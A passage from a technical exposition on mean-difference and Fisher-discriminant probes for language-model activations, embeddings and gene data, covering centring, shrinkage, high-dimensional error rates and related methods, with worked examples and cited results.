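Fisher's rule is also unaffected. The within-class covariance S uses only deviations from each class's own mean, and the midpoint between two means moves by v along with the data. Rao's scores for several classes do change, by −v·S⁻¹x + ½v·S⁻¹v, but the change is the same for every class, so the same class still has the highest score.

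The AUROC of a fixed direction w also stays the same, because subtracting v from every case lowers each score by the same amount, v·w, and so preserves the ranking. But subtracting v from w itself can change the ranking.

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) trains probes on one language model and applies them to another, after a rotation that aligns the two models' activations. Alpman and Altun could centre the training data on its own mean or on the mean of a set of neutral sentences. They point out that this choice has no effect for the mean difference or for a version of Fisher's discriminant with a simplified covariance.

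### Where the choice of origin matters

Centring matters when a calculation depends on the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero. Cosine similarity depends on it because it measures the angle between two vectors as seen from that point. Alpman and Altun tested a method that represents each prompt by its cosine similarities to 600 reference sentences. They trained probes on these representations to detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions, and tested them on a different dataset and a different model. The AUROC was 0.43 without centring, which is worse than guessing, and 0.61 with it. For telling hard mathematics problems from easy ones, however, the AUROC was slightly higher without centring, at 0.80 against 0.78.

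A second case is a raw class mean used as a direction. Take the three classes with means (100, 3, 0), (100, 0, 3) and (100, −3, −3), and add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every measurement. If we score examples by their dot product with the first class's raw mean, the first two classes have average scores of 10,009 and 10,000. The noise in the first measurement is multiplied by 100, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 100, and the AUROC for separating these two classes is 0.53. Subtracting the grand mean, (100, 0, 0), gives the centred mean (0, 3, 0). With this direction, the average scores still differ by 9, but the standard deviation falls to 3 and the AUROC rises to 0.98.

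ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, shows the problem in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. The author averaged the model's activations over about 200 stories of each of several genres and looked up which words each average pointed to most strongly in the model's vocabulary. For fantasy, science fiction and sports alike, the list began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After subtracting the mean activation over general text, the fantasy list included "Elven" and "magical", and the science fiction list "interstellar" and "asteroids". The author describes this evidence as anecdotal.

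The origin also matters when a researcher uses zero as the threshold. Petal measurements are always positive, and so are both entries of the mean difference (2.798, 1.080), so every flower scores above zero and would be classified as versicolor. Subtracting the midpoint between the class means fixes this, but subtracting the grand mean does so only when the classes are equally common.

If versicolor is nine times as common as setosa, the grand mean lies close to versicolor's mean, while the best threshold lies closer to setosa's. With the means 3 cm apart and a standard deviation of 1 cm, as in the earlier example, the grand mean is 0.3 cm from versicolor's mean. A threshold there misclassifies 38% of versicolors and 34% of all flowers, compared with 3.4% of all flowers for the best threshold. The threshold can also end up in the wrong place when a researcher centres a balanced training set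 and an unbalanced test set each on its own grand mean, because this shifts the two sets by different amounts.

The effect of centring on logistic regression depends on how the classifier is fitted. The classifier's score is w·x + b, where the intercept b sets the threshold. Shifting every x by v changes the score by w·v, which the fitting procedure can cancel by changing b. Many programs penalise large weights to prevent the classifier from fitting noise. If the penalty does not cover b, changing b does not increase it, and the weights stay the same. The liblinear program that Alpman and Altun used penalises b as well, so a shift in the data can alter the weights. On the injection task, their logistic probes reached an AUROC of 0.835 when they subtracted the mean of the training data and 0.797 when they subtracted the mean of the neutral sentences. The mean difference scored 0.781 in both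 cases, so logistic regression stayed ahead, but by a smaller margin with the neutral mean.

Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, in order of importance. Without centring, the first component of the three class means is (1, 0, 0), the direction of the grand mean, and it accounts for 30,000 of a total squared length of 30,036. Centring removes the grand mean, so the components then describe only how the classes differ. The first is now the diagonal of the second and third measurements, and it accounts for 27 of the remaining 36.

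### Fisher's first component

In 1938 Fisher separated the grand mean from the comparisons among classes by taking weighted sums of the class means, λ₁m₁ + … + λ_Km_K. For the first sum he chose weights proportional to the class sizes, which gives a multiple of the grand mean. He wrote that this component "will not represent a comparison among populations".

He then required every other component to be orthogonal to the first, which for sets of weights λ and μ means that the sum of λₖμₖ/Nₖ is zero, where Nₖ is the size of class k. Since the first component's weights are proportional to Nₖ, the condition reduces to

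λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K = 0

Adding a vector v to every class mean changes a weighted sum of the means by v times the sum of the weights, so weights that sum to zero cancel anything the classes share. The K − 1 components that remain after subtracting the grand mean therefore depend only on differences between class means. With two classes, the only remaining component is the mean difference, and its squared length relative to the within-class covariance is proportional to Hotelling's T².

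Fisher's test of whether *Iris versicolor* was a hybrid fits this scheme. If versicolor is twice as far from setosa as from virginica, then −1 times setosa's average, plus 3 times versicolor's, minus 2 times virginica's, should be zero. With the average scores of −10.8, 22.9 and 38.2 from the last section, the result is 3.1. Because the weights −1, 3 and −2 sum to zero, adding 100 to all three averages would not change this result.

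The same separation applies to the squared lengths of the vectors. Summed over all N examples, they split exactly into three parts:

Σ x·x = N g·g + Σ Nₖ|mₖ − g|² + Σ |x − mₖ|²

where |…|² is a squared length and the last sum measures each example from its own class mean. The first part belongs to the grand mean. The second is the between-class scatter, and the third is the within-class scatter. No cross terms appear, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. Centring on the grand mean deletes the first part and leaves the other two, which together make up the total scatter.

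The shared part can be large. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that in the last layer of GPT-2, the mean activations for different tokens are on average only 0.3 times as far from their common centre as that centre is from the origin.

The within-class scatter can be much larger than the between-class scatter. Abrahao grouped the activations of 14 language models by the token that came next in the text, and sorted the tokens into ten categories. In 13 of the models, differences between categories accounted for 4–12% of the total scatter, differences between tokens in the same category for 4–13%, and variation among occurrences of the same token in different contexts for the other 79–91%. The exception, GPT-2 XL, had 28% between categories and 69% within tokens. Because of this variation within classes, a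 researcher has to average many examples to estimate a class mean well, and centring on the grand mean does not reduce it.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is that the shared part is the same in every class. If it is instead 10% larger in one of them, the class means could be (100, 3, 0) and (110, 0, 3). The mean difference is then (−10, 3, −3), which points mostly along the first measurement, the one assumed to be shared. Subtracting the grand mean does not fix this, because with two classes it never changes the direction.

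The premise can also fail when effects are not additive. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2 lists of random numbers drawn from normal distributions and recorded the average activation for each combination of mean and standard deviation. To predict the averages for new combinations, they started from the average activation at a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, then added the shifts caused by changing each parameter alone. The predictions did not match the real averages. In this model, the vector that represents a change in the mean depends on the standard deviation, so a vector estimated at one standard deviation is not reliable at another. The experiment covers one narrow numerical task, and additivity may hold better for other properties.

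The second premise, that the classes match in everything else, depends on the choice of reference set. In ojorgensen's account, the average activation over sports stories has one part for sports, one for stories and one common to all text. Centring with the mean over general text removes only the common part. The word list for the sports average then began with "swirling" and "clenched", which suit dramatic prose as much as sport. Centring with the mean over stories of many genres instead produced "applause", "scoreboard" and "Wembley".

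Brain imaging offers a clear case against the third premise. Researchers record a pattern of activity across many small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels, while a person looks at faces, houses or other things. Many subtract the average pattern over all conditions before correlating one pattern with another. *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* (Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues, 2013) objects that this average is a poor estimate of what the conditions share, because it also contains the signal specific to each condition.

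They simulated two sets of recordings in which the response to faces was consistent, with a correlation of 0.7 between the sets. Every other correlation was 0.3, including the one between houses in the two sets, so houses had no distinctive pattern beyond what they shared with faces. After subtraction, the face and house patterns within each set were exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. Faces and houses now appeared equally consistent between the sets. If all the original patterns have the same variance, the correlation between sets is 0.29 for faces, 0.29 for houses, and −0.29 between faces and houses.

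Garrido and colleagues conclude that researchers should not interpret such negative correlations as opposing brain activity, and recommend working with the original data in most analyses. They also note that the subtraction does not affect the conclusion that faces and houses are distinguishable. Their objection is to using a centred vector to describe one condition alone, and it applies equally to a centred class mean in a language model.

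The part that all the classes share is sometimes useful. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, built vectors for mathematical concepts such as groups and metric spaces. Before the average over all concepts was subtracted, the vectors had a large common component. When Gangloff added an uncentred vector to a model's activations at high strength, 94% of the words the model wrote were connectives such as "So", "Therefore" and "Then". The common component appears to represent the style of a mathematical derivation. Removing it helps to distinguish groups from metric spaces, but detecting mathematics in general depends on that component.

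### Centring, whitening and projection

Centring moves the whole cloud of vectors without changing its shape or the distances between its points. Researchers often combine it with two other operations that have different effects.

Whitening stretches and squeezes the cloud until every direction has the same variance. Whitening with the within-class covariance is McLachlan's change of coordinates, which turns the nearest-mean rule into Fisher's rule. Whitening can therefore change which cases the nearest-mean rule gets wrong, whereas shifting every point by the same vector cannot.

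Projecting out a direction u of length 1 replaces each vector x with x − (x·u)u. All vectors then have a score of zero along u, so any class difference along u disappears. In the example with three classes, projecting out (1, 0, 0) gives the same class vectors as centring, because the classes do not differ in the first measurement. If one class had a mean of 101 there instead of 100, centring would keep that difference, but projection would remove it.

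Using the average activation over texts about each concept, Gangloff compared centring with projection, removing principal components, and subtracting a single baseline, such as the average over texts on history, cooking and other non-mathematical subjects. The table shows the results for one 7-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the AUROC for whether texts about a concept score higher on its parent (a more general structure that includes it) than on an unrelated structure.

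| Method | Average cosine between two concept vectors | AUROC, parent against unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract non-mathematical texts | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Subtract generic mathematical texts | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Subtract generic mathematics, then project out the "mathematics" direction | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Subtract generic mathematics, then remove ten principal components | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Subtract the average over all concepts | 0.00 | 0.90 |

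A short identity explains why a single baseline works less well. If b is the baseline, then

mₖ − b = (mₖ − g) + (g − b)

The second bracket, g − b, is the same for every concept, so all the vectors share it unless the baseline equals the grand mean. With a baseline of (90, 0, 0), the first two classes of the earlier example have the vectors (10, 3, 0) and (10, 0, 3), whose cosine is still 0.92. Projecting out one direction removes only the part of g − b that lies along it.

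The cosine of 0.00 in the last row follows almost automatically from the subtraction, so the AUROC is better evidence for centring. The centred vectors also had the highest AUROC in the other three models that Gangloff tested. On a second measure, how well the vectors separated the concepts from one another, centring was barely better than removing principal components (0.75 against 0.74).

### Removing the class difference itself

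If we subtract each example's own class mean instead of the grand mean, every class ends up with a mean of zero. The difference between the class means is then zero, so the classifier can't use it to separate the classes. Statisticians subtract the class means deliberately when they calculate the within-class covariance.

The loss extends to other linear methods. Suppose a score of the form w·x + b is judged by a convex loss function, a penalty for errors that curves upward as squared error does. Within each class, the average penalty is at least as large as the penalty for the average score. If the class means are equal, the average score is the same in both classes, so a constant equal to that average does at least as well as the varying score. *LEACE* (2023) uses the term linear guardedness for the condition that no linear score does better than a constant. He, Li and colleagues (2026),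 in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, note that this condition holds if and only if the class means are equal.

Classes with equal means can still differ. One may be more spread out than the other, and a nonlinear classifier can detect that. He and colleagues add that even a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5. If three positive examples score −1, −1 and 2 and three negative ones all score 0, both averages are zero, but the positive example scores higher in only three of the nine positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.33. However, a logistic probe fitted to optimality on such classes would give every training example the same score, so its AUROC on the training data would be exactly 0.5.

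Subtracting a case's own class mean requires knowing its class, so it is no use for new cases. The LEACE method equalises the class means without needing their labels. It subtracts the grand mean, whitens with the total covariance V, projects onto the one direction that is linearly related to the class, reverses the whitening, and subtracts the result from the original vector. For two classes with mean difference d, these steps reduce to

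x − d × [d·V⁻¹(x − g)] / [d·V⁻¹d]

V⁻¹d and S⁻¹d point in the same direction, so the numerator is a multiple of Fisher's score, measured from the grand mean. LEACE therefore uses Fisher's discriminant to measure the class and removes it along the plain mean difference.

In the example from the last section, the class means are (0, 0) and (1, 0), the variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.9. The formula replaces the first measurement with 0.5 + 0.9 times the second and leaves the second unchanged. Because the second measurement has the same mean in both classes, the new first measurement does too. The average squared change is 0.44. A plain projection around the grand mean would set the first measurement to 0.5 in every case. This also equalises the class means, but the average squared change is 1.25.

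Removing one class difference can damage another. He and colleagues study chest X-rays, where the aim is to keep the information about a collapsed lung and hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which is a common treatment for one. Suppose that tube and no-tube patients have equal means among those with a collapsed lung, and also among those without. The overall means of the two tube groups can then differ only because collapsed lungs are more frequent in one of them. That difference is

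(π₁ − π₀) × (mean with collapsed lung − mean without)

where π₁ and π₀ are the rates of collapsed lung among patients with and without a tube. If the rates differ, the overall means can be equal only if the second bracket is zero, which would remove all linear information about the diagnosis. No method can hide the tube from linear classifiers both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping the diagnosis readable to them.

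Subtracting the mean of a group other than the class can be useful. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) models a translation system's vector for a concept in a given language as the sum of an overall mean, a concept part, a language part and a remainder. It subtracts each language's mean from that language's vectors, which removes the language part. Subtracting the grand mean would leave the language part in place, because that part differs between languages.

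This works if every language covers the same concepts. Suppose two groups are the same size, but 90% of the examples in one are positive and only 10% in the other. In both groups, positive examples are higher by 1 on some measurement. This class difference adds 0.9 to the first group's mean and 0.1 to the second's. After we subtract the group means, the overall difference between positive and negative examples shrinks from 1 to 0.36, although within each group it is still 1. If one group is entirely positive and the other entirely negative, the group means are the class means, and subtracting them removes the whole difference.

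## Many dimensions and few examples: when ignoring the covariance works better

Fisher's rule uses the within-class covariance, which a researcher has to estimate from examples. With two measurements and plenty of examples, estimating it adds almost no error. Chen and Tang (2021), in *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure*, simulated the two classes from the earlier example, with means (0, 0) and (1, 0) and a correlation of 0.9, and drew 500 examples of each. Fisher's rule misclassified 12.56% of cases on average, which matches the 12.6% calculated from the exact values. But an activation has thousands of entries, and a researcher may have only a few hundred labelled examples. The estimated covariance can then be so poor that a rule that ignores it makes fewer errors.

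### Why the inverse fails

The deviations of a class's examples from their own mean sum to zero, so the last deviation follows from the others. A class of 100 examples therefore has at most 99 independent deviations, and two such classes have at most 198. If each example is a vector of 4,096 numbers, there are at least 3,898 independent directions in which the examples show no spread around their class means, so the estimated matrix S has zero variance in those directions. Inverting S would require dividing by these zeros, so S has no inverse. The true variance in those directions is not zero, but there are too few examples to measure it.

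When there are only slightly more examples than measurements, S has an inverse, but the inverse is unreliable. The cloud of sample points has perpendicular axes, like those of an ellipse, and S⁻¹d divides the part of the mean difference d along each axis by the variance along that axis. Friedman (1988), in *Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, notes that the estimated variances are too high along the longest axes and too low along the shortest. As a result, Fisher's rule gives the most weight to the directions in which the sample happened to vary least.

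Suppose 100 uncorrelated measurements all have a true variance of 1, and there are 200 examples. The estimated variances along different directions range from about 0.09 to 2.9, so Fisher's rule gives some directions 34 times the weight of others, although all should be weighted equally. Estimating S multiplies the distance between the classes, in standard deviations of the score, by about √(1 − p/n), where p is the number of measurements and n is the number of examples minus 2. The table gives the error rates for two equally frequent normal classes whose means are 3 apart. With exact means and covariance, both rules would have an error rate of 6.7%.

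| Examples per class | Nearest-mean rule | Fisher's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.1% | 8.2% |
| 100 | 8.7% | 17% |
| 55 | 10% | 35% |

Linear changes of the measurements do not affect Fisher's rule, so its error rates in the table hold for a cloud of any shape, as long as the Mahalanobis distance is 3. The error rates of the nearest-mean rule hold only for round clouds. Which rule is better depends on whether ignoring the shape of the cloud causes more errors than estimating it.

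### A rule that ignores correlations

*Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) compares Fisher's rule with a simpler one, known as the independence rule or naive Bayes, which ignores the covariances between measurements. The simpler rule divides each entry of the mean difference by the variance of that measurement. With 4,096 measurements, it needs only 4,096 variances, whereas a full covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries.

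Their theorem gives the worst error rate among all problems that have two equally frequent normal classes with the same covariance matrix and meet three conditions. The Mahalanobis distance between the classes is at least some constant c, the variance in every direction lies between two fixed positive limits, and the class means are close to zero on all but a limited number of measurements.

If p grows faster than the number of examples, the worst-case error of Fisher's rule approaches one half, which is no better than guessing. Since S has no inverse in this case, Bickel and Levina used the pseudo-inverse, which inverts S in the directions where the examples vary and returns zero in all others. This discards much of the difference between the classes. Suppose the means are 4 apart in 4,096 dimensions, each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and there are 100 examples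 per class. The 198 remaining directions contain on average only 4.8% of the squared length of the mean difference, or 22% of its length. Even with the exact mean difference, the pseudo-inverse would misclassify at least 33% of cases, compared with 2.3% for the nearest-mean rule with exact means.

The independence rule does much better. If the logarithm of p grows more slowly than the number of examples, its worst-case error tends to

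Φ(−c√K/(1 + K))

where K is the largest possible ratio between the longest and the shortest variance axis of the correlation matrix. For c = 3, this is 6.7% when K = 1, 19% when K = 10 and 30% when K = 30. Bickel and Levina estimated K at about 30 for a set of leukaemia data on which the independence rule had clearly outperformed Fisher's. They warn that so few examples give only a rough idea of K.

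The result does not cover data in which every measurement shares a large common source of variation. If every pair of measurements has a correlation of 0.5, K is p + 1, or 4,097 for 4,096 measurements, and the bound is close to one half. Chen and Tang cite the objection that limits on the variances exclude data with a few dominant directions, which are common in genomics and finance.

Fisher's rule also recovers when examples are plentiful. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Sparse Linear Discriminant Analysis by Thresholding for High Dimensional Data*, proved that it approaches the best possible error rate if p grows more slowly than the square root of the number of examples. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Taken literally, it would require more than 16 million examples for 4,096 measurements, but in the table above, five examples per measurement in each class were enough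 to bring Fisher's rule within 1.5 percentage points of the best possible rate.

### Errors in the mean difference

The class means are also estimates, so some error remains even when the covariance is left out. Bickel and Levina assumed that the means are small on most measurements, and they shrank the estimates for those measurements. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, instead used ordinary averages and allowed the class difference to lie anywhere. They showed that the independence rule can then also do no better than guessing, even if the classes are so far apart that a rule with exact means would make almost no errors. Each entry of the estimated mean difference has a small error, and these errors add up over thousands of entries, which Fan and Fan called noise accumulation.

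In the example with 4,096 dimensions and 100 examples per class, each entry of a class mean has an error variance of 1/100, so each entry of the mean difference has an error variance of 2/100. The squared errors in the 4,096 entries add up to about 81.9, while the true mean difference has a squared length of 16, or a length of 4. The error vector is almost perpendicular to the true difference, so the estimated difference has a squared length of about 97.9, or a length of about 9.9. The cosine between the estimated and true directions is therefore 4/9.9, or about 0.40.

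Scored along the estimated direction, the class averages are 4 × 0.40, or about 1.6, standard deviations apart. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one has a variance of 2, so the AUROC is Φ(1.6/√2), or about 0.87. The general formula for the cosine is

D / √(D² + 2pσ²/N)

where D is the true distance between the means, σ is the standard deviation in each direction and N is the number of examples per class.

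| Examples per class | Cosine with the true direction | AUROC | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.989 | 5.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.997 | 2.6% |
| Exact means | 1 | 0.998 | 2.3% |

This problem is not visible in the training examples. With 100 examples per class, the class averages are 9.9 standard deviations apart along the estimated direction, so the classifier separates the training examples perfectly. Even if the two classes were identical, their training averages would be about 9 standard deviations apart. A researcher therefore has to measure the AUROC on examples that were not used to compute the means. Centring doesn't help, because it leaves the mean difference and its errors unchanged.

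Knowing the exact covariance would not help in this example, because the cloud is already round. Shao and colleagues proved more generally that when p grows faster than the number of examples, Fisher's rule can become no better than guessing, even if the researcher knows the covariance exactly.

If only a few measurements differ between the classes, selecting them removes most of the noise. Suppose the whole difference in the example comes from 16 of the 4,096 measurements, each with a mean difference of 1. That is about 7 times the standard error of 0.14, whereas the largest chance difference among the other 4,080 is usually about 4 standard errors. The 16 are therefore easy to find, and the cosine based on them alone is 0.99. If the same difference is spread evenly over all 4,096 measurements, each differs by only 0.06, less than half a standard error, and selection helps little.

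Fan and Fan tested selection in a simulation with 4,500 measurements, of which about 90 differed between the classes, and 30 training examples per class. The independence rule misclassified 25% of new cases when it used every measurement. When it used only the measurements with the largest t-statistics (the difference in means divided by its standard error), the error fell to 1.3% at the best cutoff. Their procedure for choosing the cutoff from the training data kept about 30 measurements on average and had an error of 1.5%.

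### Centroids for documents and tumours

Search engines met the problem of many measurements and few examples early, because a document vector is as long as the vocabulary and a user marks only a handful of results as relevant. Rocchio's method, which the SMART retrieval system made popular around 1970, uses these marks to improve the user's query:

new query = α × old query + β × mean of relevant documents − γ × mean of nonrelevant documents

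Balke (2023), in *Information Retrieval and Web Search Engines*, derives the best query when there is no earlier query to preserve. This query maximizes the average similarity to relevant documents minus the average similarity to nonrelevant ones. For a query q of length 1, that quantity is the dot product of q with the mean difference, so the best q points along the mean difference.

Stanford NLP's *The Rocchio (1971) algorithm* suggests weights of α = 1, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.15, because relevant examples are more informative than nonrelevant ones. These weights don't give a pure difference of means, because anything that all the documents share stays in the new query at 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.6 of its strength, in addition to what the old query contained.

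The same centroids can sort documents into topics by the nearest-mean rule. Stanford NLP's *Rocchio classification* warns that a single centroid represents a class badly if the class has two clusters. For example, documents about Burma may form two clusters because the country changed its name to Myanmar. The rule also produces many false positives when one class is a narrow topic and the other is everything else, because the second class is so widely scattered that some of its documents lie closer to the narrow topic's centroid than to their own.

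Tibshirani, Hastie and colleagues (2002), in *Diagnosis of multiple cancer types by shrunken centroids of gene expression*, classified four types of childhood tumour from the activity levels of 2,308 genes, using 63 training samples. The nearest-mean rule made 5 errors on 20 test samples. Their method, nearest shrunken centroids, made none and used only 43 genes.

For each gene, the method takes the difference between each class mean and the grand mean and divides it by its standard error plus a small constant. It then moves each result toward zero by a fixed amount, which was 4.34 for the tumours, and sets any value closer to zero than that to zero. A value of 6 becomes 1.66, −5 becomes −0.66, and 3 becomes 0. If a gene's value is zero for every class, its adjusted means are all the same, so it no longer affects the classification. Tibshirani and colleagues chose the amount by cross-validation,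 which repeatedly sets aside part of the training data and tests the classifier on it.

Shrinking moves the class means toward the grand mean, so the result depends on the grand mean, although the nearest-mean rule on its own does not. If the class means were shrunk toward the origin instead, a gene with high activity in every tumour would look important, even if its activity did not differ between types.

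On leukaemia data with 7,129 genes, shrunken centroids used 21 genes and made 2 errors on 34 test samples. An earlier method used 50 genes and made 4 errors. A difference of two errors is weak evidence that shrunken centroids are more accurate, but they needed fewer than half as many genes.

Selecting genes one at a time can also go wrong, because a measurement with no mean difference can still be useful. Mai, Zou and Yuan (2011), in *A Direct Approach to Sparse Discriminant Analysis in Ultra-high Dimensions*, give an example with 25 measurements, each with variance 1 and correlation 0.5 with every other. If the class means differ by 1 on the first five measurements and not at all on the rest, Fisher's discriminant uses all 25. If they differ by 3 on the first five and by 2.5 on the rest, it uses only the first five.

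In the first of these cases, Fisher's rule has an error rate of 7.8% with exact values, compared with 26% for the nearest-mean rule. Even with everything estimated from 20 examples per class, the error rate of Fisher's rule is only about 23%. So ignoring correlations is not always better for small samples. It helps when there are many measurements per example, or when the correlations matter little for separating the classes.

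### From Fisher's discriminant to the mean difference

Between trusting the estimated covariance and ignoring it lies shrinkage, which pulls the estimate toward a simpler matrix. Friedman, whose paper appeared in a journal in 1989, replaced S with

(1 − γ)S + γvI

where v is the average variance of the measurements, I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and γ is between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 0 gives Fisher's rule, and setting it to 1 gives the nearest-mean rule. In the example with 100 measurements and 200 examples, γ = 0.5 changes the range of estimated variances from 0.09–2.9 to 0.54–1.96. The largest is then 3.6 times the smallest instead of 34 times. Friedman also used a second setting, which controls how far the classes share one covariance matrix, and chose both by cross-validation.

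In *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, Ledoit and Wolf (2004) derived a formula for computing the amount of shrinkage from the data without cross-validation. They call a matrix well-conditioned if inverting it does not amplify estimation error. The formula is designed to make the covariance estimate as accurate as possible, which does not always minimize classification errors.

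Shrinkage toward the identity produces a family of directions:

w(λ) = (S + λI)⁻¹d

Friedman's rule belongs to this family, with λ = γv/(1 − γ). When λ is very large, S hardly matters next to λI, so the direction is approximately d/λ, the mean difference rescaled. As λ approaches zero, the direction approaches Fisher's discriminant, provided S has an inverse. Researchers have since used members of this family to detect hallucinations and compared them for detection and steering.

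In the example with means (0, 0) and (1, 0) and an estimated correlation of 0.9, the weights are proportional to (1 + λ, −0.9). The table shows the results both if that estimate is right and if the true correlation is 0.

| λ | Weights | Error rate if the correlation is 0.9 | Error rate if it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 12.6% | 35.5% |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 21.2% | 32.4% |
| 9 | (1, −0.09) | 29.3% | 30.9% |
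| Infinite | (1, 0) | 30.9% | 30.9% |

A larger λ gives up some of the benefit of a correct estimate in exchange for protection against a wrong one.

When S has no inverse, a tiny positive λ gives a very different classifier from the pseudo-inverse. In directions where the training examples do not vary within a class, S + λI has the value λ, so computing w(λ) involves dividing by a tiny number. This gives these directions almost all the weight, while the pseudo-inverse gives them none. In the example with 4,096 dimensions and 100 examples per class, these directions contain 95% of the squared length of the mean difference. With estimated means, the error rate is about 43% with the pseudo-inverse, 21.5% with a tiny λ and 21% with the plain mean difference. Bickel and Levina's theorem about Fisher's rule therefore does not apply to versions with shrinkage.

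Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, found an extreme case of this failure. One discriminant method uses a pseudo-inverse to compute the matrix that determines its directions. When every class has the same number of examples, that matrix is exactly zero, so rounding errors determined the directions. Changing the number of processor threads changed the accuracy by up to 57 percentage points. Adding a positive λ before inverting fixed the problem.

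### Logistic regression with a strong penalty

Logistic regression never computes a covariance matrix, but with a strong penalty on the weights it also gives the mean difference. Label the two classes y = 1 and y = −1, and write s = w·x + b for the score of an example. Logistic regression minimises

average of ln(1 + e^(−ys)) + (λ/2) w·w

Many programs do this by gradient descent, which starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces this quantity fastest. At the start, every score is zero, and the direction of fastest decrease is half the average of yx. With equal classes, the average of yx is (m₁ − m₀)/2, so the first step is along

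(m₁ − m₀)/4

which is a quarter of the mean difference. At the minimum, the pull of the data on the weights has to balance the pull of the penalty, λw. A very large λ keeps the weights and scores close to zero, so the pull of the data is still about d/4. The solution is therefore approximately w = d/(4λ), which points along the mean difference.

The next term in the approximation brings in the covariance. When the scores are small but not negligible, and the data are centred on the grand mean, the solution satisfies

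(V + 4λI)w = d

where V is the total covariance. As in Fisher's regression, having V in place of S does not change the direction. The solution therefore points in the same direction as the member of the family whose λ is four times the penalty. As the penalty weakens, logistic regression at first moves from the mean difference toward Fisher's discriminant. With a very weak penalty the scores become large, and the approximation no longer holds.

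Centring matters when the classes are unequal in size. Without an intercept, the first step is along p₁m₁ − p₀m₀, where p₁ and p₀ are the class frequencies. If 90% of the examples belong to one class, this vector contains 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times any component that all the examples share. Subtracting the grand mean first changes the vector to 2p₁p₀(m₁ − m₀), again a multiple of the mean difference. Fitting an unpenalised intercept has the same effect, because the intercept absorbs the difference in class frequencies.

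### Embeddings with two to ten examples per class

Qu compared these methods on embeddings, each a single vector that a model computes to represent a whole text. The three embedding models were MiniLM (384 dimensions), BGE-large (1,024) and E5-Mistral (4,096). E5-Mistral is a text-generating language model adapted to produce embeddings. The four datasets ranged from news articles on 4 topics to customer requests of 150 kinds. Qu used 2, 3, 5 or 10 training examples per class, which gave 48 combinations of model, dataset and number of examples. For each combination, Qu averaged the results over ten random draws of the examples.

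Fisher's rule with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage did at least as well as the nearest-mean rule in only 20 of the 48 settings, and at least as well as logistic regression with a tuned penalty in 26. But the results depended strongly on the embedding model. On E5-Mistral, Fisher's rule with shrinkage beat the nearest-mean rule in all 16 settings, by an average of 7.1 percentage points, and it beat logistic regression by an average of 3.1 points. On BGE-large, it was worse than the nearest-mean rule in all 16 settings. The table shows the accuracies for sorting banking questions into 77 types with five examples of each.

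| | MiniLM | BGE-large | E5-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-mean rule | 76.8% | 84.6% | 60.2% |
| Fisher's rule with shrinkage | 77.1% | 82.1% | 76.0% |
| Logistic regression | 79.7% | 85.4% | 72.0% |

Five examples of a class are far too few to estimate its covariance, but Qu pooled the deviations from all the class means, which gives 308 independent deviations with 77 classes. The news data, with two examples per class, gives only four independent deviations, yet shrinkage still beat the nearest-mean rule on E5-Mistral.

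The high dimension of E5-Mistral does not explain the difference. When Qu reduced its embeddings to 1,024 dimensions, the same number as BGE-large, shrinkage still beat the nearest-mean rule on the banking questions, 75.4% to 63.3%. Qu suggests that ordinary distances between E5-Mistral's embeddings reflect meaning poorly and that weighting by the covariance partly corrects this, but did not measure the shape of the clouds the embeddings form. E5-Mistral was the only model of its kind in the study, so the pattern may not hold for others.

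More examples narrowed the gap between E5-Mistral and BGE-large under both fitted methods. As the number of examples per class rose from two to thirty, E5-Mistral's shortfall on the banking questions fell from 21.7 percentage points to 4.0 with logistic regression and from 11.7 to 2.5 with shrinkage.

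## The large common vector in word embeddings, image features and language-model activations

Subtracting the grand mean can make a large difference only if the grand mean is large compared with the vectors. It is moderately large in word embeddings, and in the inner layers of language models it often makes up nearly the whole vector. But its size is a poor predictor of how much centring helps.

### Word embeddings and All-but-the-Top

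A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, learned from the words that tend to occur near it. Two widely used sets from the 2010s, word2vec and GloVe, give each word 300 numbers and place words with similar meanings in similar directions. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) noticed that the word vectors in each set share a common vector. The word2vec vectors have an average length of 2.04, and the mean of all three million vectors has a length of 0.69. If the vectors pointed in all directions equally, the mean would be close to zero. For GloVe, the two lengths are 8.30 and 3.15.

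After subtracting the mean, Mu and Viswanath found that a few principal components accounted for much of the remaining variance. The top two largely reflected how often a word occurs. They therefore subtract the mean and then project out the top components, about one for every hundred dimensions.

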